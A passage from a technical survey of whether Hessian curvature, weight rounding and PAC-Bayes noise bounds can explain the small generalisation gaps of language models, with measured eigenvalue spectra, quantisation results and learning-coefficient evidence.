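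However, this guarantee contains the sixth power of a logarithm. For a single list of a billion weights, that factor adds about 17 bits per weight, even if the unspecified constants in the theorem are set to 1. Its contribution grows by about 0.4 bits with each tenfold increase in size, enough to cancel the fall for s = 1.2. The fully proved version is therefore far too loose to explain why 4 bits are enough.

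The argument applies LDLQ to all the model's weights at once. For a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up about two million terabytes at 16 bits per entry. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this version can't be run, and offer the argument as a reason to think that good rounded models exist.

### What practical methods use instead

Practical methods work on one layer at a time. Chee and colleagues minimise the average squared change in a layer's outputs, E‖(Ŵ − W)x‖², where W is the layer's weight matrix, Ŵ is its quantised version, and x is an input to the layer. This has the same form as eᵀHe, with H replaced by the average of xxᵀ over some sample text. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this average is a matrix with about 17 million entries.

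This proxy ignores how much a change in the layer's outputs affects the loss. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) describes three approximations that make the Hessian computable. The first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from the gradients of the loss. The second estimates the Fisher matrix from sample text, and the third replaces each layer's estimate with a product of two small matrices. One matrix describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes how sensitive the loss is to the layer's outputs.

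*Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) proves a result closer to what the curvature argument requires. It bounds the second-order error under a layer's true Hessian in terms of the error under such a product and how closely the product aligns with that Hessian. But the bound covers one layer at a time, and the Hessian is that of the divergence between the original and rounded models' predictions, not of the training loss.

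Despite these differences, the practical methods partly test the theory. Chee and colleagues proved that GPTQ, which Finzi and colleagues used on Pythia, is equivalent to LDLQ without the rotation. They rounded the weights of OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with and without a random rotation. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, calculated from their perplexities.

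| Bits per weight | Nearest rounding | Nearest rounding, rotated | GPTQ | LDLQ, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 5.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 8.38 | 0.23 | 2.01 | 0.18 |

At 2 bits, GPTQ raises the loss by 2.01 nats without the rotation and by 0.18 nats with it. Some of that improvement comes from the method's other preprocessing, which rescales the weights and narrows the range of allowed values. At 4 bits, the rotation makes almost no difference to GPTQ.

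If the allowed values include both ends of the range, b bits give a spacing of 1/(2^b − 1) of the range. Under the quadratic approximation, going from 3 bits to 2 should then multiply the loss rise by (7/3)², or about 5.4. The table shows a factor of 7.7 for rotated LDLQ, so the approximation is roughly right at this scale but underestimates the loss rise as rounding gets coarser.

It is less clear whether larger models tolerate coarse rounding better. Finzi and colleagues cite Tseng and colleagues as evidence that larger models do, but add that the effect is weak with GPTQ. The results for Llama 2 at 2 bits per weight depend on the test text, when perplexity is again converted into the rise in loss in nats.

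| Llama 2 model | WikiText2 | C4 (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 70B | 0.23 | 0.14 |

On web pages, the increase in loss shrinks steadily as models get larger, falling by a third between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but on Wikipedia articles the largest model has the largest increase.

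## What do measured Hessian spectra of language models show?

Under the curvature argument, larger models need fewer bits per weight if Tr(H^(1/2)), the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's eigenvalues, grows more slowly than √N. Testing this requires spectra from models of several sizes, measured down to very small eigenvalues, which can make up most of the sum. Researchers have estimated spectra for models with up to 120 billion parameters, but their methods at that scale are too coarse to resolve the small eigenvalues. The most detailed measurement covers a single model with 150 million parameters, and its eigenvalues fall slightly too slowly to meet the condition.

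### Estimating eigenvalues from matrix products

A large model's Hessian is too big to write out, but it is possible to multiply it by a vector v without forming it. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, so two gradient computations are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ ( ∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv) ) / 2ε

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ε is a small step. Automatic differentiation can also compute Hv without a finite step, by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and v.

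With random vectors, these products give estimates of sums over the eigenvalues of H. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀHv is Tr(H), the sum of the eigenvalues. One random vector is often enough to estimate the trace for a large model, because vᵀHv averages over millions of directions.

Tr(H^(1/2)) is harder to estimate, since we can't multiply by H^(1/2) directly. The usual method is stochastic Lanczos quadrature. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by H, removes the parts of the result that lie along earlier vectors, rescales what is left to length 1, and repeats. After m steps, the recorded coefficients form an m × m table whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. These are the Ritz values θ_i. Each one stands for a group of eigenvalues of H and has a weight ω_i, which is roughly the fraction of all eigenvalues in that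 group. The estimate is then

Tr(H^(1/2)) ≈ N·(ω₁√θ₁ + … + ω_m√θ_m)

In the earlier two-weight example, the curvatures were 100 and 0.04, so Tr(H^(1/2)) is 10 + 0.2 = 10.2. If the starting vector points equally along both weights, one step gives a single Ritz value of 50.02, and the estimate is 2 × √50.02, or about 14.1. Two steps give Ritz values of 100 and 0.04, each with a quadrature weight of one half, and the estimate is exactly 10.2.

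If no eigenvalue is negative, stopping after too few steps always overestimates the number of bits a model needs, apart from rounding error.

Lanczos finds the largest eigenvalues first and reaches the small ones slowly. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which is a hundredth for 10 steps and about a millionth for 1,200.

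More steps require much more memory. Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors less orthogonal, and the method then finds the same eigenvalues again. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, found several of these "ghost eigenvalues" after only 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Storing every earlier vector and making each new one orthogonal to all of them prevents this. Meterez and colleagues did so for 1,200 steps, which took about 750 gigabytes for a model with 168 million parameters, including its embeddings. The same procedure on a 70-billion-parameter model would take over 300 terabytes.

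The step ε is another source of error. A very small step magnifies rounding errors in the gradients, while a large one mixes in curvature from other points. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found that large eigenvalues of Pythia-160M stood out clearly from the rest for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

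### Ten steps on a 70-billion-parameter model

Granziol ran 10 Lanczos steps, without storing the earlier vectors, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. In a run on Wikipedia text, a single Ritz value of 0.0145 carried almost all the weight. In a run on news articles, the dominant value was 0.0000011. The other nine Ritz values in each run, some of which were in the tens of thousands, together carried less than a billionth of the weight.

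With an acceptable loss rise of a third of a nat, the bits formula gives about 18 bits per weight for the first run's Ritz value and about 11 for the second's. About 5 bits of each figure come from slack in the proof and from the assumption that weights lie between 0 and 1. That still leaves about 13 and 6 bits, whereas Llama 2 models of the same size work at 2 bits, where their loss rises by only about 0.2 nats.

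Granziol thinks repeating the first run with another random vector would probably give a result like the second. The second value is only about ten times the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic, and Granziol leaves open whether these directions are exactly flat or only nearly flat. The difference matters for the bits formula, though hardly for most other purposes. The formula adds up the square roots of 70 billion eigenvalues, so even an average curvature of one millionth adds several bits per weight.

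Some of the large values are probably ghosts too. The news run has Ritz values of about −72,200 and −71,500, and the second has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵, whereas a single genuine eigenvalue among 70 billion would typically have a weight of about 10⁻¹¹.

### The evidence from Pythia-70M

Finzi and colleagues estimated the Hessian spectrum of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the Pile. With less data, the largest eigenvalue grew and more of the spectrum was negative. Random-matrix theory predicts both effects, because sampling noise in the Hessian's entries spreads out its eigenvalues. The Hessian on the full training data should therefore have less negative curvature than the Hessian on any of the three samples. Estimates of Tr(H^(1/2)) were almost the same for different random vectors and settled after relatively few Lanczos steps.

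Finzi and colleagues inferred that Tr(H^(1/2)) grows more slowly than N from how quickly the density of eigenvalues decreases with distance from zero. This conclusion is weaker than the √N condition, but it still requires measurements at more than one model size. If 99.9% of the eigenvalues in every model were zero and the rest were 1, each model's spectrum would be heavily concentrated at zero, but Tr(H^(1/2)) would be 0.001N, which is proportional to N.

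Their theoretical results don't fill this gap. One theorem guarantees an accurate Lanczos estimate given enough steps, but the required number grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the largest is 1 and the ratio is 10 billion, an error of at most 10% requires over 600,000 steps. Finzi and colleagues call this theorem overly conservative and offer another to explain why a single random vector is enough. The second theorem assumes that the moments of the spectrum, such as the average eigenvalue, do not depend on the model's size. If that were true, Tr(H^(1/2)) would grow in proportion to N, and larger models would need more bits per weight.

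### Negative eigenvalues

Finzi and colleagues remove negative eigenvalues by adding |λ_min|, the size of the most negative one, to every eigenvalue. This adds about N·√|λ_min| to Tr(H^(1/2)). It also makes the smallest eigenvalue zero, so the ratio in their accuracy theorem becomes infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

For a model with 70 million parameters, the bits formula gives 4 bits per weight only if |λ_min| is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model had a Ritz value of about −82,000 on Wikipedia text. Shifting its spectrum by that much would raise the formula's result to about 29 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits developers normally use to store each weight of such models.

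Replacing negative eigenvalues with zero avoids this problem, and some evidence suggests that they mostly disappear on a model's own training data. When Granziol used more of the Pile to estimate the spectrum of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, the negative eigenvalues vanished. On Wikipedia text, using more data shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. Granziol describes the Wikipedia text as data the model had not been trained on, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the contrast may have another cause.

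Other measurements are less favourable. Meterez and colleagues trained a model on the web corpus FineWeb and found negative eigenvalues when they evaluated it on 10 million tokens from the same corpus. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. Their estimate used 10 Lanczos steps and sequences of only 64 tokens from Wikipedia, and they describe it as only indicative because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

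Granziol and Juarev also report that curvature becomes more stable as models grow. Their evidence is that the spectrum of Pythia-1.4B changed little as the step ε varied between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, whereas Pythia-160M's changed somewhat more. This shows how sensitive the measurement is to ε, but it doesn't show how Tr(H^(1/2)) changes with N.

### How fast the eigenvalues decay

If the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−s) and the largest eigenvalue stays the same as models grow, the number of bits per weight falls with model size only when s is greater than 1.

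Published exponents are either rank exponents or density exponents, which are easy to confuse. The rank exponent s describes how quickly eigenvalues fall when sorted from largest to smallest. The density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−β), where β is the density exponent. They are related by s = 1/(β − 1), so β = 2 corresponds to s = 1.

In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), Xie, Tang and colleagues fitted power laws to the Hessian spectra of LeNet, a small image classifier, on four datasets. Their density exponents were between 1.91 and 1.99, which give values of s between 1.01 and 1.10. The fits mainly covered the largest thousand or so eigenvalues. Their test rejected a power law for untrained networks. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (2025), Tang, Gu and colleagues extended the finding to language models, but according to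 Granziol and Juarev, only to those with fewer than a billion parameters.

Meterez and colleagues measured much more of the spectrum. They trained a model with 150 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 3 billion tokens, the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For the smallest batch sizes (the number of text sequences per training step), the spectrum had two parts. The first was a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary, mostly belonging to the layer that produces the predictions. The second was a long tail of smaller eigenvalues, spread across all the layers in proportion to their size.

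Fits to the tail gave s of about 0.65 for the Hessian and about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues because it leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs. The figure for the Hessian is less certain because Lanczos has to resolve large eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the tail.

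The last column below gives the change in bits per weight that the formula predicts for a tenfold larger model if the exponent and the largest eigenvalue stay the same. This figure omits the slowly growing logarithm, which adds another 0.07 bits.

| Spectrum | Rank exponent s | Change in bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, largest eigenvalues | 1.01 to 1.10 | −0.01 to −0.17 |
| 150M language model, Gauss-Newton tail | 0.96 | +0.07 |
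| 150M language model, Hessian tail | 0.65 | +0.58 |

Both measurements for the language model are on the wrong side of the threshold. But the Gauss-Newton exponent is so close to 1 that it matters more how the height of the tail changes as models grow, and Meterez and colleagues studied only one model size. The tail kept the same shape across batch sizes, and the spectrum changed little over the second half of training, so it is plausible that the shape is similar in larger models. These results don't show how the height changes with model size.

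Most of Tr(H^(1/2)) also lies beyond the measured range. The tails matched between about the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue. If the Gauss-Newton power law continued to the last of the model's 168 million eigenvalues, those after the 10 millionth would contribute 77% of the sum. If they fell faster than the power law, the model would need fewer bits than the fit implies. The matrices also include a separate learning-rate multiplier for each layer, so they are not exactly the H in the bits formula.

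Cho and Han (2026) give a much more favourable exponent in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They state that the eigenvalues of pretrained language models fall roughly as k^(−2), which would save about 1.5 bits per weight with each tenfold increase in size. They take the figure from *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Liang and colleagues, and say that they haven't verified it for the models they used, so their paper isn't independent evidence for it. Cho and Han use 2 as a rank exponent. If it were a density exponent, like the values near 2 that Xie and colleagues found, it would correspond to s = 1 and there would be no saving.

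### Curvature between layers

Practical rounding methods treat each layer separately, so they in effect ignore the Hessian blocks that link weights in different layers. To test how much this leaves out, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian by a random vector v, repeated the calculation with v set to zero outside one layer, and compared the two results for that layer's weights. The results would be identical if the layers didn't interact.

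On Wikipedia text, the difference for Qwen-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, was on average 94% as long as the full result. Squaring this gives the approximate share of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries that lies outside the diagonal blocks, 88%. If all entries were equally large, the share would be 96%, because the model has 28 layers. The Hessian is therefore far from block-diagonal.

For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, the average difference was 121%, but this result is less reliable. With exact products and a random v, the relative error should be close to √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two results. This formula predicts 95% for Qwen (c = 0.31), which is close to the measured value, and 100% for the DeepSeek model (c = 0.004). The remaining 21 percentage points for DeepSeek are probably numerical error.

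Layer-by-layer rounding can still be accurate despite these errors. If the rounding errors in different layers are independent and average to zero, the interactions between layers contribute nothing to the expected rise in loss, however large the off-diagonal blocks are. But a layer-by-layer method can't choose errors in one layer to cancel errors in another. The curvature argument assumes a method that rounds the whole model at once and can use this cancellation, so results from practical methods may underestimate how well a model can be rounded.

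### Is the loss quadratic enough?

Meterez and colleagues also tested how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate. They saved their model at every tenth of training and, from each checkpoint, trained for another tenth of the token budget on this approximation, which they based on the Gauss-Newton matrix. From the checkpoint 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the budget. From the halfway checkpoint, it did so for at most 1.9%.

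This supports using a quadratic late in training, but rounding is different because it moves every weight at once, regardless of the path training would take. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with rounded weights. The distance between the rounded and unrounded weights was 16% of the length of the weight vector at 4 bits and 70% at 1 bit. The expansion can fail badly over such distances, as it did in the earlier experiment with rounded weights.

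### Do larger models lose less when rounded?

A direct test that doesn't use the spectrum is to round the weights of models of different sizes to the same number of bits and measure how much the loss rises. Finzi and colleagues found that for Pythia models rounded to 4 bits, this rise, called the quantisation gap, shrank as the models grew. Their results are useful because every model had about the same number of tokens per parameter. But the gap was small to begin with, and it was measured directly only for the middle-sized models.

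The 2-bit results for Llama 2 cover larger models. One more bit per weight cuts the rise in loss to about a quarter, so the improvement on web pages between 7 and 70 billion parameters is equivalent to needing 0.29 fewer bits per weight, which would tighten the bound by about 0.13 nats. The worse result on Wikipedia articles is equivalent to needing 0.14 more bits per weight.

Even the improvement on web pages may not be due to size. Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so the smallest had about 290 tokens per parameter and the largest about 29. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2025) found that rounding a pretrained model does more damage the more data it was trained on, and that the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore be easier to round because it was trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

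Their result implies that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss from rounding should stay roughly constant as models grow. The number of bits per weight and the complexity C would then stay constant too, and the penalty in the compute-optimal bound would remain around 2 nats. Finzi and colleagues' measurements instead suggest a small improvement as models grow, but not enough to change the penalty much.

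Training on more text would still tighten the bound. Even if the loss from rounding rose in proportion to the number of tokens per parameter, ten times as many tokens would require only 1.7 more bits per weight. If the weights started at 4 bits each, C would fall to about a seventh of its value, compared with a tenth if they stayed at 4 bits.

Developers can also get below 4 bits by including rounding in training. Li and colleagues found that this moves a model to flatter parts of the loss surface. After 80,000 steps, the largest eigenvalues had a magnitude of about 6 with 3-bit weights, 2 with 2-bit weights and less than 1 with 1-bit weights. The share of eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero was 41% at 3 bits, 55% at 2 bits and 63% at 1 bit. The Hessian at a model's ordinary trained weights therefore doesn't determine how few bits a model of that size could use, because training with rounding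 can find different weights. This training takes extra computation, about 10% as much as pretraining even at 4 bits.

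## Can curvature bound the generalisation gap directly?

In theory, curvature can bound the generalisation gap directly. The rounding argument used curvature to shorten an explicit code for the weights, but an older argument needs no code. It adds random noise to the trained weights, and the complexity depends on how much noise each direction tolerates. A nearly flat direction adds almost nothing to the complexity, whereas a separately rounded weight adds at least 1 bit. Researchers have proved non-vacuous bounds this way for small networks, but no one appears to have published a curvature bound with a non-vacuous value for a pretrained language model.

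### Replacing the trained model with a noisy one

A PAC-Bayes bound compares a prior P over models, fixed before seeing the data, with a posterior Q that we choose afterwards in any way we like. Suppose there are n independent data points and the loss lies between 0 and 1. A version that Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, take from McAllester implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

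expected loss ≤ 2·[ training loss + (KL(Q‖P) + log 1/δ)/n ]

Both losses are averages over models drawn from Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. The factor of 2 can be brought closer to 1, but this increases the multiplier on the divergence term.

Let P be a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights w₀, with variance σ² in every direction. Let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, with variance s_i along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The noise is symmetric, so the gradient term in the loss averages to zero. With eigenvalues λ_i, the noise raises the training loss by about

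½·(λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ_N s_N)

and the divergence is

½·Σ_i [ s_i/σ² − 1 − log(s_i/σ²) ] + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²)

Less noise keeps the loss low but moves Q further from P. To find the best compromise, multiply the rise in loss by n and add the divergence. Direction i then contributes

½·[ nλ_i s_i + s_i/σ² − 1 − log(s_i/σ²) ]

The derivative with respect to s_i is zero at s_i = σ²/(1 + nσ²λ_i). At that value the first two terms add up to 1 and cancel the −1, which leaves ½·log(1 + nσ²λ_i). The total complexity is therefore

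K = ½·Σ_i log(1 + nσ²λ_i) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²)

and the bound is twice the sum of the training loss at w and (K + log 1/δ)/n. If the loss has a range of Δ instead of 1, n/Δ replaces n throughout.

Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, proves that this formula is exact for models that are linear in their parameters and have Gaussian errors. For other models it is an approximation.

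### What each direction costs

Direction i contributes ½·log₂(1 + nσ²λ_i) bits. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the prior's width to the posterior's, so it measures, in bits, how many distinguishable positions the data have narrowed down to one.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 0.04, if σ is 0.5 and n is 100, the steep direction contributes 5.6 bits and the nearly flat one contributes 0.5. A third direction with a curvature of 0.0004 would contribute only 0.007 bits. A direction's contribution becomes noticeable when its curvature λ_i reaches about 1/(nσ²), which is 0.04 here. More data lowers this threshold, so more directions contribute noticeably.

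*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) uses a related count called effective dimensionality, Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + z). Eigenvalues far above z count as about 1, and those far below it count as about 0. If z = 1/(nσ²), the optimal noise raises the training loss by exactly the effective dimensionality divided by 2n.

The second term of K depends on how far training moved the weights. If a typical weight moved by σ, this term adds half a nat, or 0.7 bits, for each weight, however flat the loss is. A prior ten times wider cuts that to 0.007 bits but also lowers the curvature threshold a hundredfold. We must choose σ without looking at the data, or add a penalty to the bound for the choice. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes a search over fewer than 20,000 preset values, which adds at most about 10 nats to the total.

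These ideas are older than the bounds. Achille and colleagues credit Hinton and van Camp (1993) with showing that the sum we minimised is the length of a code for the training labels and the weights together. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected flat minima with short descriptions in 1997. Dziugaite and Roy obtained their 2017 bound for handwritten digits by searching numerically for a good Gaussian posterior. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) tightened that kind of bound by aligning the noise with the approximate eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian.

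In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) describe a version of the bound by Yang and colleagues that uses the Hessian's eigenvalues explicitly and is non-vacuous for two small networks on handwritten digits. It counts the eigenvalues above 1/(2(n − 1)σ²), which differs from the threshold above by a factor of about 2.

Chen and colleagues also estimated a related count by retraining networks on subsets of the data. The estimate was 231 for an image network with 43,746 weights, and 5,777 for a recurrent text network with 13.5 million. It estimates how many directions the data determine, but it is not a bound. The inequality they use to connect it to PAC-Bayes adds only KL/n to the training loss, without the factor of 2. This inequality does not hold in general. They call it looser than the usual square-root form, but it is tighter whenever KL is less than n.

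### From the formula to a valid bound

The quadratic approximation can be wrong for a real network, but the bound doesn't have to rely on it. We can use the Hessian to choose the noise, calculate the divergence exactly, and then measure the training loss of models with that noise added. A poor approximation then makes the bound looser but not invalid.

A bound that contains the approximation itself can fail. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) discusses a second-order flatness term that turned negative in experiments on a small image network, so optimising the noise level would have given a bound of minus infinity.

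Another shortcut is to replace the trained network with its linear approximation and apply the exact theorem for linear models. Miani shows that this isn't valid, because the theorem requires a linear model fixed before seeing the data, and the approximation depends on the trained weights and therefore on the data.

All these bounds apply to a randomly perturbed model, while people use the trained one. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) calculates exactly how much the generalisation gap changes when the trained model replaces the perturbed one. The change is the amount by which noise raises the training loss minus the amount by which it raises the expected loss. In the quadratic approximation, this is positive only if the loss curves more sharply on the training data than on new data, along the directions of the noise. Nobody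 can observe the curvature on all new data, so the paper bounds the change using assumptions about how smooth the loss and the network are.

### A theorem with only the trace

If the prior and posterior have the same variance s in every direction, the divergence is just ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s), and the loss rises by ½·s·Tr(H). Suppose the weights moved a distance of at most r. Minimising ½·s·Tr(H) + r²/(2sn) over s gives

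r·√( Tr(H)/n )

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, prove a theorem of this form. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and C, that it has second derivatives, and that the Hessian changes at a limited rate as the weights move. They also assume that every allowed set of weights lies within a radius r, and that the Hessian's trace is at most α for every such set of weights and every possible data point. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε close to zero,

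expected loss ≤ (1 + ε)·training loss + (1 + ε)·√( Cαr²/n ) + O( n^(−3/4)·log(1/δ) )

The last term hides constants, and the proof includes a part that grows with the square root of the number of weights.

Zhang and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because its scale matches the gaps they measured in fine-tuned models. But they measured the trace at the trained weights and averaged it over data, whereas α is the largest trace anywhere in the region. When they fine-tuned ResNet-34, an image network, on 3,334 photographs of aircraft, the trace was 5,471. Even with that smaller value in place of α, the middle term is 1.28·r when C is 1. This exceeds the maximum possible loss unless fine-tuning moved the weight vector by less than 0.78.

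In these experiments, the approximation behind the theorem, half the noise variance times the trace, predicted the measured rise in loss to within 3%, though the noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The theorem also led to a training method that penalises the trace. On CIFAR-10 images, this method cut the trace from 4,128 to 1,728 and raised test accuracy from 96.1% to 97.6%.

### Sharpness depends on how we write the weights

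In 2017, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that the curvature of a minimum can change without changing what the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies a positive input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the loss is ½·(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Transformers have similar symmetries. For example, doubling the query weights in an attention layer and halving the key weights leaves every attention score unchanged.

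Sharpness alone therefore can't explain why a network generalises. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem because they also include the distance term. With a prior centred on zero, σ = 1 and n = 100, K is 3.7 nats at (1, 1) and 54.6 nats at (10, 0.1). Both values give valid bounds. Since the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, we can rescale the weights after training to get the lowest bound, without adding a penalty for the search. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) similarly note in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that rescalings which reduce the sharpness often increase the norm.

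Some researchers instead redefine sharpness so that rescaling doesn't affect it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses Tr(G⁻¹H), where G is a matrix that depends on the weights and defines distances between them. The paper derives a PAC-Bayes bound from this quantity, but the proof appears to have a mistake. It replaces a term in an upper bound with a smaller one, so the result may no longer be an upper bound.

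Another reply is to choose a prior with no preferred scale. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) uses one proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w, and describes it as the only scale-invariant prior. Multiplying both a weight and its noise by ten then leaves the weight's penalty unchanged. However, the total probability under this prior is infinite, so a valid bound needs a version restricted to a finite range, and choosing that range reintroduces a scale.

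### Does sharpness predict which models generalise?

A measure of generalisation only has to rank models correctly, while a bound has to be at least as large as the true loss. This makes it easy to turn a bound into a measure by deleting parts of it. *Rényi Sharpness*, for instance, reduces a PAC-Bayes bound to 1/σ², where σ is the noise that the model tolerates. This quantity can still rank models, but it is no longer an upper bound on their loss.

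Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared 40 measures on image classifiers and found that PAC-Bayes measures and some sharpness measures tracked the generalisation gap well. Dziugaite and colleagues then showed that the results depended heavily on the experimental conditions. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), all the measures failed in a significant number of experiments.

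Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated this kind of test with blurred, corrupted or otherwise perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They trained many versions of three convolutional networks and used each measure to pick a version without access to the altered images. The score, called normalised regret, is 0 if the chosen version has the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, and 1 if it has the largest.

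| How the version was picked | Mean normalised regret |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.132 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 |
| Accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 |
| At random | 0.394 |

Sharpness did far better than chance, but the intervals around the first four scores overlap, so it isn't clear that sharpness beats a simple held-out test. The model with the smallest gap also may not be the most accurate. When two versions differed only in learning rate, many measures ranked them about as well as chance, or worse. Nakai and colleagues tested no transformers and warn against extending the rankings to them.

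Zhang and colleagues' results include a counterexample. On Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs, ordinary training gave the largest trace of the five methods they compared and also the highest test accuracy, 80.0%. Their method gave the smallest trace and an accuracy of 78.1%.

A low Hessian trace is not enough for a useful bound either. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that a bound covering every minimum whose trace is below some limit becomes vacuous once that limit is high enough. A useful bound has to include another property of the model, such as how far its weights moved.

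### Minima where the Hessian is zero

The eigenvalue formula counts a direction with zero curvature as unconstrained by the data. But a loss can have zero curvature at its minimum and still rise away from it, as w⁴ does around w = 0. In such directions, the Hessian underestimates how precisely the data determine the weights.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses volume instead. Consider all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε raised to some power, and that power is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give the exact definition, which also allows for a power of log(1/ε). For an ordinary minimum with N weights and no zero eigenvalues, the LLC is N/2. Here are some examples with two weights:

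| Loss near the minimum | Hessian eigenvalues | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2, 2 | 1 |
| w₁² | 2, 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²·w₂² | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 0, 0 | 1/4 |

When n is large, the complexity is approximately LLC·log n. This agrees with the eigenvalue formula in the first two rows, where each non-zero eigenvalue adds about ½·log n. In the last two rows, the eigenvalue formula gives zero even though the data constrain the weights.

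Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved a matching result for codes in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They constructed a code that describes a model and then the data, and showed that its length exceeds the best possible by LLC·log n plus smaller terms. They assume that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, but neither assumption holds for a language model trained on text.

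In Watanabe's theory, the expected loss of a Bayesian average over models trained on n tokens exceeds the lowest possible loss by about LLC/n. The LLC is at most N/2 for a model with N parameters, so with 20 tokens per parameter the excess would be at most 0.025 nats. That is much closer to the tiny gaps researchers observe than the 2-nat penalty in the compute-optimal bound. But the result describes the limit where n grows and the model size stays fixed, so it doesn't bound the gap of any particular model.

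### Comparing the LLC with compressibility in Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues also argue that rounding a model without raising its loss by more than ε takes about

b ≈ (LLC/N)·log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. They get this by requiring the volume of one cell of the rounding grid to be no larger than the volume of the low-loss region. This is only a heuristic, because a long, thin region can have plenty of volume without containing a whole cell. The random rotation in the rounding argument addresses the same problem.

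They tested the idea on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Within each model, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98.

The R² overstates the strength of this evidence. The fits leave out some checkpoints. The formula predicts that the number of bits rises linearly with the LLC, so the number of allowed values should rise exponentially, though linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. Most importantly, the LLC and the number of allowed values both increase during training. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the number of allowed values against the training step,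 so the correlation may partly reflect how long the model had trained.

Other compression methods gave looser relationships with the LLC. Under factorisation, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the share of parameters that a model had to keep generally rose with the LLC, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model this share levelled off late in training. Randomly removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare with the LLC.

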